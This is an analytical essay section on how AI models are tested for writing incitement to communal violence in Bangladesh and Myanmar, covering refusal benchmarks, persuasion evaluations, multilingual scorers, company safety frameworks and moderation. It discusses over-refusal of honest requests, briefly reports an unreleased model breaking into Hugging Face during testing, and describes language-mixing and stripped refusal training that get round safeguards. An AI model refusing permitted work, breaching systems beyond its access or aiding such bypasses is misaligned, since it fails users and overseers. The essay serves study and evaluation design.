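A refusal test sends a model harmful requests and counts how often it complies. AILuminate, which the industry consortium MLCommons launched in December 2024, is one of the largest. Its prompts cover 12 hazard categories, and the model answers each one with no earlier conversation. A group of other language models, trained for this task, judges whether each answer breaks the benchmark's rules. MLCommons then converts the share of violations into one of five grades. A model gets the top grade if fewer than 0.1 per cent of its answers break the rules, or fewer than 12 answers to the 12,000 prompts in the official set. The other grades depend on how the model compares with a reference built from existing models. AILuminate began in English, and MLCommons has since worked on versions in French, Chinese and Hindi.

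AILuminate has no separate category for incitement. A request for a demeaning post falls under hate, a request for a post that encourages killing falls under violent crimes, and a request for a false accusation against a named neighbour probably falls under defamation. A developer who looked only at the hate results could miss the kind of post that preceded most of the attacks in Bangladesh.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) reports a similar test. Anthropic sent the model harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages: Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. It counted an answer as harmless if the answer did not help with the requested harm. On the API, which software developers use to connect directly to the model, 94.67 per cent of answers were harmless, so about one request in 19 got some help. On Claude's website,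 where Anthropic adds standing safety instructions to every conversation, 99.53 per cent were harmless, so about one request in 213 got some help. Anthropic measured both rates without the extra filters that it runs on its products.

Testing in the seven languages is an improvement on August 2025, when Anthropic ran a shortened set of these tests on Claude Opus 4.1 in English only. But a model's score in Hindi is weak evidence of how it would do in Bangla, and weaker evidence for Burmese, which has a different script and belongs to another language family.

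These percentages combine all 16 policy areas, so they do not measure incitement separately. If every area had the same number of prompts, a model could comply with every request in one area, refuse everything else and still score 93.75 per cent. The actual results were not that uneven. Claude Fable 5.1 scored nearly two points lower on the API than Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic traced most of that gap to questions about illegal drugs and a smaller part to targeted violence. Anthropic also graded strictly. In one case the model refused to name a dose for an injection but explained how to inject more safely, and Anthropic's graders marked detail of this sort as harmful.

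Anthropic also tests longer conversations. Its policy experts describe a user's aims and tactics, an older Claude model plays that user, and graders check whether the tested model behaves properly throughout. On the API, the new model did worse on violent extremism than its predecessor, Claude Mythos 5. Reviewers found the new model slightly more willing to speak as an extremist when the user presented the request as an academic or historical exercise.

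A new set of these conversations covers influence operations. It has 16 scenarios with ten conversations each, and some of the requests look like ordinary office work, such as editing copy or sorting posts into categories. Partial help counts as a failure. In one example, the model helped write messages for a social media campaign but refused to draw up a coordinated posting schedule or invent past activity for the accounts, which would have made them look like independent people. The Burmese army's staff did much the same work by hand, so this test is closer to what happened in Myanmar than a test that asks for a hateful paragraph.

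OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an update from October, both report the company's tests under the heading "Evaluations with Challenging Prompts", in a part on "safe completions". Since GPT-5 (August 2025), OpenAI has trained its models to help as far as they safely can instead of choosing between full compliance and flat refusal. Counting refusals then no longer works, and a scorer has to judge how much harm an answer could do.

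GPT-5's system card also showed how much results depend on the choice of prompts. The reasoning version of GPT-5 gave an acceptable answer nearly every time on OpenAI's standard prompts about hate, but about 88 per cent of the time on harder conversations involving non-violent hate, which were modelled on real use. Neither figure measures how often GPT-5 wrote hate speech for its users, since most users never ask for any.

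Google has published less detail. Its model card for Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, mainly reported how much the safety scores had changed since Gemini 2.5 Pro, across all of Google's content rules combined. It did not report how often the model wrote hate speech on request.

Even a precise refusal rate implies different risks for a single trigger post and for a sustained campaign. If a model refuses 99 per cent of requests and every attempt is independent, somebody who wants one rumour and asks 100 times has a 63 per cent chance of getting it. Somebody who wants 10,000 posts has to send about a million requests, which the company would probably notice. In practice the attempts aren't independent. A model may refuse one wording every time and accept another every time, so a user who finds a wording that works can easily produce a whole campaign.

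Refusal tests also measure whether a model will write incitement, not how well it can. A model that refuses every request might still write persuasive propaganda if someone removed its safeguards. Another might comply every time but produce Burmese text that readers in Mandalay would find unconvincing.

### Tests of whether a model tries to persuade

Matthew Kowal and colleagues introduced the Attempt to Persuade Eval in *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025). The researchers tell a model to persuade a user of a claim. The claims range from harmless opinions through conspiracy theories to harmful ones, such as that the user should join a terrorist group. A second model replies as the user over several turns. A third model judges whether the first model tried to persuade the user, and the score is the share of cases in which it did.

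The test measures only whether a model tries to persuade, so a clumsy argument counts as much as a brilliant one. It counts responses that open with a warning and then argue the case anyway, as well as polite persuasion, which a toxicity score would miss. Many of the leading models of mid-2025 often tried to persuade, even on harmful topics, and they did so more often when the researchers worded prompts to get round safeguards.

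One of Anthropic's tests covers more than writing. According to *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a summary of the method, the model is given the tools of a simulated social network and must run a whole campaign there while moderators and opponents interfere. One of the two scenarios is a campaign to keep people from voting. Anthropic uses a version of the model without much of its refusal training, so the result reflects what the model can do.

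In September 2026 that version of the new Claude model scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its second threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic still called the result inconclusive, because the test uses simulated people and seems to have become too easy to distinguish between models. Anthropic could make the test harder, but the simulated people are a bigger problem, since nobody has checked whether they fall for the same things as people in Cox's Bazar. Anthropic has since released a newer model, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of its system card, again lists a section on influence campaigns.

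### Measuring effects on people

The persuasion experiments described in the previous section base their scores on people's opinions. Participants give an opinion, read a text or talk with a model, and give their opinion again. Researchers then compare their average change with that of a group that did something else.

Such experiments can also show whether cheaper tests predict effects on people. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Canfer Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India who talked with a model about public policy, money or health. The researchers counted how often the model used manipulative tactics and measured whether people changed their beliefs and behaviour. The counts did not reliably predict the changes. This weakens the fourth premise, because tests like the Attempt to Persuade Eval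 measure only what the model does. If counts of tactics don't reliably predict whether people will sign a petition or move money, they are unlikely to predict whether people will join a mob.

### Languages and dialects

*Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) reviews 37 benchmarks, 27 for safety and 10 for general ability. Only 7 of the safety benchmarks focus on low-resource languages, which have little digital text for training and testing AI, compared with 9 of the ability benchmarks. The ability benchmarks show that researchers know how to collect material in these languages. Bangla often counts as low-resource, even though it has about 230 million native speakers. The review names two benchmarks made specially for Bangla and none for Burmese.

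Most of the benchmarks rely at least partly on translation from English. MultiJail, for example, consists of 315 English prompts translated into nine other languages. Models tested on it produced harmful output about three times as often in languages with little data as in those with plenty. Translation saves money, but it can introduce errors into the test. In one project, 71 per cent of the Bangla translations contained errors before software and human editors reduced the figure to 12 per cent. The paper on another benchmark reports that ChatGPT refused to translate unsafe sentences and sometimes altered unsafe answers.

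Even a perfect translation of an English test would keep an American idea of what a harmful request looks like. For BengaliMoralBench, 30 Bangla speakers wrote 3,000 items themselves, on subjects such as how to behave during a power cut, which translating an English test would not have produced. Prompts that draw on local values may also elicit many more unsafe answers. ChatGPT gave unsafe answers to 53 per cent of the tricky prompts in FLAMES, a Chinese benchmark that draws on Chinese values, compared with 1.6 and 3.1 per cent on two other Chinese benchmarks with simpler prompts. The trickiness of the prompts may account for as much of that gap as the values do.

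According to Mustafa and Wu, 18 of the 27 safety benchmarks make no allowance for dialect or mixed languages, though people use both on Facebook. Many people around Ramu speak Chittagonian, which other Bangladeshis find hard to follow. On an Indonesian benchmark, models that seemed safe in formal Indonesian gave unsafe answers much more often in colloquial Indonesian or in regional languages such as Javanese. In another study, attempts to get round a model's safeguards succeeded 46.7 per cent more often when researchers mixed several languages in one sentence than when they used English alone.

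Automatic scorers also perform poorly in some languages. A benchmark from Singapore tested WildGuard, a program that detects harmful text. On a measure of accuracy called F1, it scored about 79 per cent in Singlish, the local mixture of English with Malay, Tamil and Chinese dialects, but only about 2 per cent in Tamil. A scorer with such a low F1 seldom recognises harmful text, so almost any model would look safe if researchers used WildGuard to grade a refusal test in Tamil. Researchers could not rely on a reassuring result in Burmese until they had checked the scorer against the judgement of people who read Burmese.

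Mustafa and Wu's counts depend partly on judgement. Mustafa scored all 37 benchmarks, and Wu rescored 12 of them without seeing the first scores. Their scores matched exactly on only 51 per cent of the items, but were within one point on 92 per cent. Agreement on dialect was among the lowest, so other judges might have counted 16 or 20 instead of 18. Mustafa and Wu later settled their differences and tightened the definitions.

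### How Bangla datasets label violent posts

A few research groups have built collections of Bangla posts connected with communal violence, and developers could use these to train a scorer. The best known, Vio-Lens, by Sourav Saha and colleagues (2023), contains 6,046 YouTube comments about violent incidents in Bangladesh and the neighbouring Indian state of West Bengal. Annotators sorted the comments into three classes. "Direct violence" covers threats, including threats to kill people, wreck their property or drive them out. "Passive violence" covers abuse and attempts to justify violence, and "non-violence" covers everything else.

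In a 2023 competition, the best program reached a macro F1 of about 0.76 out of a possible 1 on these three classes. F1 combines precision, the share of comments the program assigns to a class that belong there, with recall, the share of comments in that class that the program finds. Macro F1 is the average of the classes' F1 scores, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

Khondoker and colleagues used a larger collection of 12,791 comments with finer labels. The annotators, who included social scientists, a linguist and a psychologist, recorded whether a comment targeted people for their religion, their ethnicity, their language or region, or none of these. They also recorded whether it demeaned people, expressed strong dislike, excused or falsely alleged wrongdoing, or expressed a wish to harm somebody. Unlike a toxicity score, this scheme therefore covers false accusations.

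The researchers had too few examples to use the finer categories. About 35 per cent of the comments were violent, and about a quarter of those, roughly 1,200, targeted a religion. When the researchers divided these further, some groups had very few comments, and one had only one. They went back to the four broad classes, so the program was no longer trained to distinguish an accusation from an insult. It reached a macro F1 of 0.60, which rose to 0.63 after they added 1,794 comments and combined several models. If precision and recall were about equal, a program at that level would miss more than a third of the comments it should find, and more than a third of its flags would be wrong.

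Many of the program's mistakes came from missing context, and it sometimes made them with high confidence. One comment in the collection asks the goddess Durga to destroy "these demons". A Hindu writing this after the Cumilla attacks might have meant the men who burned the temples or all Muslims, or might only have been reciting a festival prayer in which Durga slays a demon. A person who had seen the video being commented on could probably tell which was meant, but a program that sees only the sentence has to guess.

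Small errors in a scorer can also distort a refusal test, particularly when the model rarely gives harmful answers. For example, a scorer might catch 80 per cent of harmful answers and wrongly flag 2 per cent of harmless ones. The table shows the results it would give for two models that each answer 1,000 requests.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are really harmful | 10 | 20 |
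| Harmful answers the scorer catches | 8 | 16 |
| Harmless answers it wrongly flags | 20 | 20 |
| Harmful answers in the published result | 28 | 36 |

Model B is twice as bad as model A but looks only about 30 per cent worse in the published result. A Bangla scorer with an F1 of 0.63 might well make more errors than this one.

The collections also don't show which comments lead to violence, and better software would not change that. People wrote the Vio-Lens comments in response to videos about violence that had already happened, and nobody has traced whether any comment led to more. A program that reproduced every label would find the comments that annotators consider violent, but it might miss a calm message about petrol that could lead to an attack.

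BanglaGuard, a 2026 benchmark in Mustafa and Wu's review, tests language models directly in Bangla. It separately reports how many harmful requests a model answers and how many harmless ones it refuses, so readers can at least tell whether a model is safe because it understands the request or because it refuses nearly everything in Bangla.

### What a score on isolated text leaves out

Most tests include only one of the five elements that Susan Benesch uses to judge how dangerous speech is, the message. The table compares what a test includes with what was present in the attacks.

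| Element | What a typical test supplies | An example from the attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Message | The full text | A warning that Muslims would attack around 11 September |
| Audience | Nobody, a simulated user or paid volunteers | Members of religious Facebook groups |
| Context | At most a sentence in the prompt | Hundreds of people in Ramu for market day |
| Speaker | A chatbot | Wirathu, a monk with a large following |
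| Medium | A chat window | A live broadcast in Debhata that told people where to gather |

A researcher could supply some of the missing context by writing a fictional speaker and audience into the prompt. A model asked to write as a famous preacher might produce more forceful text. But the preacher's influence comes from the years people have spent listening to him, and a test can't reproduce that by mentioning him.

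Tests that score one text at a time also miss harm that depends on the number or order of posts. No test would flag a post on the page the Burmese army ran for a beauty queen, or any one of the mild comments that a crowd of accounts posing as neighbours might leave. Anthropic's influence scenarios are meant to address this by following a conversation over many turns and penalising partial help, but a careful user could spread the work over several accounts or several companies' models.

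Scores can mislead in the other direction as well. A fact-checker who asks a model to summarise the rumour in Bhola so as to deny it may get nearly the same sentences as someone who wants to spread it. A scorer that judges only the text has to treat both answers alike.

Scores on these tests do not show whether a model would cause attacks. They are more useful for narrower purposes, such as finding out whether a new version writes hate speech more readily than the last one.

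### A sketch of a better test

A better test would start with people who know how attacks begin. In Bangladesh these might be reporters who covered Ramu or Debhata, fact-checkers from Dismislab, and Hindus and Buddhists from towns where crowds have burned houses. In Myanmar they might include Muslims from Mandalay and some of the religious leaders who checked rumours in Shwebo. Similar experts helped collect and label posts for the 2023 study of Burmese hate speech mentioned in the first section.

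The experts would write the requests themselves, in the Bangla or Burmese that people type on their phones. Many requests should look ordinary, because an agitator's requests often would. He might ask a model to rewrite a rumour as a news item or write ten different comments agreeing with it. Some requests should be for images or voice recordings, since a forged screenshot did more damage in Ramu than any text. The experts would also write honest requests that resemble the harmful ones, such as a village committee's request for a notice denying the same rumour.

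Testers would then run all the requests twice, once on the product customers get and once on a version not trained to refuse. The first run measures what an agitator could get from the model today, and the second measures what he could get if he found a way round the safeguards.

To measure added capability, the test also needs a comparison with people. Local writers could all get the same brief and two hours to complete it. Half would use a language model, and the other half would have only a search engine, old posts and a photo editor. If both halves do equally well, the model has added nothing, even if its posts are unpleasant. The brief for this part can be harmless, such as convincing readers that the ferry in an invented district will stop running for a week. This would measure speed, fluency and believability, though it might understate the difference if writers are already good at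 hateful rumours and less practised at harmless ones.

Only the experts would read hostile posts. They would rate the posts without being told which ones a person wrote. Each post would appear several times, with different short descriptions of who publishes it, to whom and in what week. Suppose the experts give a local writer's post 3 out of 10 when an unknown account publishes it in a quiet week, and 8 out of 10 when a famous preacher publishes it during a festival. If the model's version gets 4 with the quiet-week description, changing the writer moves the rating by one point, while changing the speaker and timing moves it by five. Most current tests would measure only the one-point difference between writers.

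Expert ratings are still opinions, so they need checking against events. Testers could mix in real posts from past years, with the names changed. Some would have preceded an attack, and others would have been just as hostile but not followed by one. If the experts can't tell the two kinds apart, their ratings don't predict harm, and the test doesn't satisfy the fourth premise.

That check needs a record of accusations that includes those that did not lead to an attack, and neither country has one. The record would also have to be long, because if one accusation in 100 leads to an attack, a list of 1,000 would contain only about ten attacks.

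A test like this would be slow and expensive, and its results would apply to one country for a few years at most. It would also leave out most of what an AI agent could do by running accounts and answering comments. Testers could add a simulated network like Anthropic's, with local experts writing the simulated users, but they would have the same difficulty showing that those users behave like real ones.

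### Ethical limits

No researcher should show effective incitement to people who might act on it, even if they consent to read it. If a volunteer in Cox's Bazar agrees to read a false accusation against a Buddhist neighbour, the neighbour's house might be burned, and he has not agreed to that risk.

Running an incitement experiment in secret would be worse than running it openly. Between late 2024 and early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI accounts to post well over a thousand comments in a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Some accounts posed as a rape victim or a trauma counsellor. The forum's members had not consented, and after they protested, the researchers decided not to publish the results. That study took place in a forum meant for argument, with little risk of violence, whereas a secret test of incitement could lead to physical attacks.

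Researchers can tell participants the truth afterwards, and experiments on conspiracy theories suggest that a correction works fairly well. But a participant can take a screenshot of a post before the correction. Rumours in Myanmar and Bangladesh have spread as copied text, so one leaked post could keep circulating without any explanation that it came from a study.

Tests on the public must be limited to mild outcomes on harmless subjects. Researchers can ask whether readers believe the ferry rumour and whether they would check it before passing it on, but not whether they would join in violence.

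The experts who read the hostile posts also need protection. Some will have lost homes or relatives in attacks that began with similar words. They should be able to stop at any time, and nobody should publish their names, since a mob could attack someone it suspected of writing the posts. A collection of the posts sorted by how well they work would also be dangerous. Testers could publish the method and the scores, restrict access to the posts, and delete them when the study ends.

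These rules prevent any experiment with a model from testing the last stages of the causal chain. Researchers can study those stages without writing incitement by following real accusations as they appear. If they see a crowd forming, they have to warn the family and call the police, even if that spoils the data.

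## What would such tests change, and what would they cost?

An incitement evaluation is useful only if a bad result would lead somebody to act differently, and if that action would do more good than harm. This is the fifth premise of the argument. Developers have tested for hateful output for years, and how they responded to the results gives some idea of what they would do here.

### Decisions that a result could change

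If a test found that a new model can write far more believable Bangla rumours than local writers can, its developer could respond in at least five ways.

| Decision | What the developer would do | Known cases involving hate or incitement |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Train the model to turn down such requests | Common; OpenAI did this before it released GPT-4 |
| Output filters | Run a separate program that catches hateful text | Common; OpenAI also offers one to outside software developers |
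| Account monitoring | Find and ban users who run campaigns | OpenAI bans accounts behind influence operations, mostly over political propaganda |
| Language coverage | Test and train in more languages | OpenAI improved its filter for Bangla in 2024 |
| Delayed release | Hold the model back until safeguards improve | GPT-2 in 2019; none known since |

Companies also write rules for their customers. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) forbid using its products for "hate-based violence" and allow the company to withhold access, but such a rule works only if somebody notices the violation.

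Some tests accompany a repair. In September 2024, for example, OpenAI replaced the filter it offers to software developers and reported how the new one performed in 40 languages. Performance in Bangla improved 5.6-fold on the company's measure, one of the largest gains, which was possible only because the old filter had been so poor in that language.

Delays are much rarer. In February 2019 OpenAI released only a small version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news and abusive posts. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute in California then showed that they could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for several extremist ideologies. OpenAI still published the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

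Developers still delay models over other risks. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused work on its Astra model in August 2026 after finding that the model might have reached the company's critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI had set that threshold before it had the result, but it has had no threshold for persuasion since April 2025.

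### Persuasion in the companies' safety frameworks

Developers of the most capable models publish safety frameworks, which list dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each would require. In December 2023 OpenAI included persuasion in its Preparedness Framework, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and a model's ability to act on its own. It rated each risk on a scale from low to critical. At the critical level for persuasion, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a model could convince "almost anyone to take action" on a belief that went against their interests.

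A model could be far below OpenAI's critical level for persuasion and still be very useful to an agitator gathering a crowd. The crowd at the hospital in Debhata was small, and many people in it were presumably angry before anyone called on them to gather. OpenAI rated models such as GPT-4o as medium for persuasion and released them, because its framework held back only models that remained at high or critical after safeguards.

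In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) limits the tracked risks to those that are plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its rules for how models behave, its restrictions on political campaigning, and its investigations of misuse.

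Incitement meets some of these criteria better than others. It can lead to deaths, which are irremediable, but no existing test measures well how much a model's text would raise the risk of an attack. It is also hard to call the risk new, because forgers in Bangladesh set off riots long before they had AI.

Oren Etzioni, the founder of a group that fights AI-made political fakes, told Fortune (2025) that the change "strikes me as a mistake" when models were becoming more persuasive. An anonymous AI safety researcher told the magazine that terms of service were a reasonable way to deal with malicious persuasion, and that companies would find the risk hard to evaluate before release. Mowshowitz accepts that society has to deal with much of the problem, but thinks that this doesn't excuse OpenAI from doing its part.

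The anonymous researcher's point about timing is strong in the case of mobs. Nobody knows before release which preacher will use the model or in which town, while after release investigators can at least look at what real users ask for. But they will notice a campaign of thousands of posts more easily than a single request for a rumour, and the mob may have gathered and dispersed by the time they read that request.

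OpenAI wrote a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with laws in California and the EU. This one does list harmful manipulation, which it defines to include influence operations and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion. OpenAI describes three levels of capability, with examples, for cyberattacks but none for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and says that monitoring after release may work better than tests before it.

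The size of the harm matters too. OpenAI counts a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage as a severe harm. The 2013 riots in Meiktila, with at least 44 known deaths, would have fallen just short of that death toll. Attacks like the one in Ramu could happen in Bangladesh every month without any one of them reaching it.

In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. According to Constantin, the reasons were Astra's hacking ability and an unreleased model that, during testing, broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Neither is a reason to add persuasion back to the framework.

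Google DeepMind (2025), by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its framework in September of that year. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the relevant level if it can substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, "over the course of interactions with the model", so that severe additional harm could reasonably follow. The level concerns capability beyond what would exist in a world without generative AI. If a model reached it, the company would have to review safeguards such as account monitoring before a public release.

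Google DeepMind's wording fits a chatbot that persuades someone in conversation better than it fits a rumour, because a person who reads a Facebook post never interacts with the model that wrote it. Google DeepMind also argues against very costly measures to prevent the theft of such a model, because it expects manipulation to do harm relatively slowly and thinks society can defend itself. That is reasonable for a campaign that lasts for years, but people in Debhata had one day to defend themselves.

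The company also calls this level exploratory. Google DeepMind (2026) mentions it alongside the company's experiments on people, which are better evidence than a count of refusals.

Anthropic has covered harmful manipulation in its Frontier Compliance Framework since December 2025. It still released the model whose score on simulated influence campaigns it had called inconclusive. All three developers now have a document that mentions manipulation, but none is known to have withheld a model because of manipulation, or to have said in advance what incitement score would lead it to withhold one.

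### What the EU and China require

The EU's AI Act places legal duties on companies that offer general-purpose models. A company can show that it meets these duties by following a code of practice the European Commission published in July 2025. The code is voluntary, and its safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models, as the website EU Artificial Intelligence Act explains.

According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies that follow this chapter must always assess four risks: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The code describes manipulation as aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions, so a false accusation spread within one market town does not fit the description.

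Companies must also look for other risks, including risks to fundamental rights, and a company could decide that incitement is one of these. European Partnership for Democracy (2025), a network of groups that support democracy, complains that the code's language on manipulation is too vague. The group is writing about elections, but the criticism applies at least as well to mob violence. The Act also defines these risks by their impact on the EU's market, so a company could probably comply without considering its models' effects in Cox's Bazar.

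China's rules are more specific. Since August 2023, public AI services in mainland China may not generate content that promotes ethnic hatred, ethnic discrimination, terrorism or violence. Technical requirements from February 2024, which have since become a national standard, set out how to test for this. A company needs at least 500 questions that its model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. When tested on a sample from each set, the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5 per cent of those it should answer.

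Testing both is a good idea, because a model then can't pass by refusing everything. But the same rules forbid content that incites subversion of the state or separatism, and the questions to refuse cover those subjects too. A member of a persecuted minority could easily break these rules by describing the persecution. The Rabat Plan of Action warns about this use of incitement laws. The rules also apply only to services for the public in mainland China, so they would not cover a Chinese model that someone in Mandalay downloads.

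### Models that anyone can download

Refusal training only hinders people who have to use that company's product. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone with suitable computers can download them, train away the refusals and run the model in private. Myanmar's army had up to 700 people working on its covert pages, so it could surely find a few technicians to do this.

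In 2025 the security company Recorded Future reported such a case, involving a network of pro-Russian fake news sites with ties to the one that Wack and colleagues had studied. It found that the network was running uncensored versions of Llama 3, a downloadable model from Meta, on its own computers, so it did not have to rely on Western companies' services.

When Google DeepMind decides whether a risk is acceptable, it considers whether other public models are equally capable and have few safeguards. If so, it reasons that releasing its own model adds little risk. This reasoning is sound for a single release, but if every developer follows it, they can all cite the model with the weakest safeguards to justify their own releases.

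The usual reply is that many people use the easiest tool, even when they could get another. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had stopped five covert campaigns from Russia, China, Iran and Israel that used its models. Several had links to governments or well-funded organisations, yet they were using a commercial American product. But OpenAI can see only the campaigns that use its models, so we can't learn from its report how many others had chosen a downloaded model.

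The effect of a refusal depends on what the person would do next. It would hardly hinder someone forging a single accusation, or an army with its own technicians. It would most hinder a small nationalist group that plans thousands of posts but has no programmer. This is a real benefit if such groups are common, but nobody has counted them.

Downloadable models might also write worse Burmese than the leading commercial ones, which would make the objection much weaker. An incitement evaluation of both kinds of model would help settle this. Strict refusals also have a disadvantage, because if a campaign switches to running a model on its own computers, the company's investigators can no longer see its activity.

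### Honest requests that a model refuses

People who try to stop hatred have to handle a lot of hateful material. An investigator may need 400 abusive Burmese posts translated for a court, or a moderator may want to know whether a word is a slur in one district and harmless in the next. If a developer responds to a bad incitement score by making its model more cautious, these people may lose a useful tool.

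No well-known study has measured how often models refuse such requests in Bangla or Burmese, so the evidence comes from general tests in English. *XSTest* (2023), by Paul Röttger and colleagues, contains 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. Meta's Llama 2, with its standard instructions, refused 38 per cent of them outright, while GPT-4 refused about 6 per cent.

Those models are old, and newer ones refuse fewer harmless requests. Anthropic's 2025 reports gave refusal rates well under 1 per cent. Most of the requests tested were probably easier to recognise as harmless than a request to translate 400 pieces of abuse.

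*OR-Bench* (2024), by Justin Cui and colleagues, tested many models on harmful prompts and on harmless ones that look suspicious. Models that refused more of the harmful prompts also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones, with a rank correlation of nearly 0.9, where 1 means identical rankings. With better training, a developer can make a model refuse more harmful prompts without refusing more harmless ones, but only if the developer measures both kinds of refusal.

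Even a small rise in wrongful refusals can affect many people, since honest users probably far outnumber agitators. Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot about hateful posts in Bangla, and ten of them want to stir up violence. A stricter version refuses five of the ten, but also 5 per cent of the other 990, or about 50 people. Whether the stricter version is better depends on what the five would have done without the chatbot, and on how easily the 50 can get their work done another way.

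Platforms' filters have already done damage of this kind. In *Video Unavailable* (2020), Human Rights Watch checked more than 5,000 posts and videos it had cited as evidence in its reports, and found that 11 per cent had disappeared. A chatbot's refusal is less serious because the evidence still exists and a human translator can read it, though the effect may be much the same for a small group that can't afford a translator.

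Some people also want help replying to hateful posts. In 2021 Dominik Hangartner and colleagues published an experiment on 1,350 Twitter users who had posted racist or xenophobic messages. Replies that appealed to empathy for the victims led the users to delete somewhat more of their old messages and write slightly fewer new ones. So a model that refuses to read a hateful post might prevent a useful reply.

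However, the loss may be smaller than it seems. In *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech* (2024), Dominik Bär and colleagues tested AI-written replies in a similar experiment. Replies tailored to each hateful post did not reduce hate speech and may have increased it. A standard warning about the consequences, which can be sent without a language model, worked better.

### Models as moderators

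A better-supported use of language models is to explain to moderators why a post might hurt people they know little about. Das, Alam and colleagues (2026) built a tool for this around GPT-4, described in *Mod-Guide*. They worked with 22 members of two minorities in Bangladesh, Hindus and the Chakma (a mostly Buddhist people from the south-eastern hills). Over a month, the participants collected 132 examples of speech they found insensitive and explained what was wrong with each.

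When somebody enters a new text, the program looks up similar examples and explanations and gives them to GPT-4 (retrieval-augmented generation). GPT-4 then writes feedback in Bangla, in the role of a teacher, a judge or one of three other characters.

The explanations sometimes improved GPT-4's answers. One post told people who wanted the army to leave the hills that they knew nothing about the subject. Without the explanations, GPT-4 flagged nothing in the post as insensitive. With them, it labeled the post dismissive and suggested a gentler version, and an expert from the Indigenous community found this answer more accurate.

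In another case, a post mocked people guarding Hindu temples, and its writer offered to help if anyone needed the idols broken. The tool's feedback called the post disrespectful to people who worship idols and recommended wording that would promote mutual respect. It did not mention the main problem, the offer to break the idols, although crowds in Bangladesh have wrecked many temples. A moderator who followed this advice would have asked someone volunteering for an attack only to be more respectful.

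The evaluation was small, with two experts checking the facts in responses to ten posts and 15 people choosing the feedback they found most useful. Indigenous participants preferred different roles from Bengali participants. Religion made no clear difference, but 15 people are too few to rule out an effect. Models newer than GPT-4 would probably make fewer mistakes.

A tool like this needs a model that will read insults, find similar ones, and discuss them frankly. If developers make models more cautious, they could offer moderators and human rights groups a less restricted version after checking who they are. Checking takes staff, and small organisations in Myanmar may have good reasons not to give a foreign company their names.

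### What happens to hateful posts on Facebook now

Better moderation is the natural alternative to compare with testing models, because it would reduce the reach of human-written posts as well as AI-written ones. Human Rights Myanmar's year-long study tested how well moderation works. The group found its 612 hateful posts on Facebook, Telegram and TikTok through keyword searches, the platforms' recommendations and tips from other organisations, so the sample is not representative.

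The group then followed the 232 Facebook posts. After a month, 132 had disappeared. The group used ordinary accounts inside Myanmar to report the remaining 100, and appealed whenever Facebook rejected a report. Facebook removed only three posts after the reports and 13 more after the appeals, which left 84.

Human Rights Myanmar waited a median of four days for an answer to a report and another six and a half for an answer to an appeal. Most rejections came exactly 96 or 120 hours after the group sent the report. It suspects that Facebook may close some reports automatically at a deadline, but cannot prove this. Even a genuine review after four days would come too late to stop a post from triggering violence.

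Very few of the Facebook posts called for violence. The group placed each post in one or more categories:

| Type of content | Share of the 232 Facebook posts |
|---|---|
| Slurs, stereotypes or mockery | 75% |
| Claims that a whole group is criminal or dangerous | 61% |
| Invented events or misleading material | 22% |
| Comparisons with animals, disease or rubbish | 14% |
| Sexual or gender-based humiliation | 5% |
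| Calls for, or approval of, physical harm | 1% |

The last figure is too low because the researchers immediately reported the most dangerous posts and left them out of the study. They say that including these posts would not have changed the order of the categories. On Telegram and TikTok, the share was 13 per cent.

A test that asked a model only for calls to violence would therefore miss nearly everything in this collection. Slurs are the most common, but that is not enough reason to give them the most weight in a test, because the study did not look for a link between these posts and attacks. The accusations in Mandalay and Ramu belonged in the category of invented events, which makes up less than a quarter of the posts.

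### Meta's changes since January 2025

In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta, Facebook's owner, would aim for more speech and fewer mistakes. The company relaxed its rules on hateful content and set its automatic systems to focus on illegal and very serious posts. For other posts, it would rely more on user reports, the method that removed three posts out of 100 in Myanmar.

Human Rights Myanmar compares Facebook's worldwide figures for the second halves of 2024 and 2025. Removals for hateful conduct fell from 12.2 million to 2.5 million, and removals for violence and incitement fell from 11.5 million to 1.4 million. In late 2024, Facebook's systems found at least 95 per cent of both kinds before any user reported them. A year later, they found between 66 and 81 per cent.

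Some of the posts that now stay up would previously have been removed by mistake. Meta estimated at the time that one or two of every ten removals were mistakes. Correcting only those would have reduced removals for hateful conduct to about 10 or 11 million, so the rest of the drop must have other causes, such as the looser rules, less searching, or fewer hateful posts. The totals don't show how much each cause contributed. They also cover the whole world, and there is no earlier study of the same kind from Myanmar to compare with the new one.

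Ashley Kinseth argues in New Mandala that governments should now make the platforms act. She points out that Malaysia's communications regulator has moved quickly against other viral falsehoods but not against the campaign targeting the Rohingya. But a government can abuse such powers, as Myanmar's generals would.

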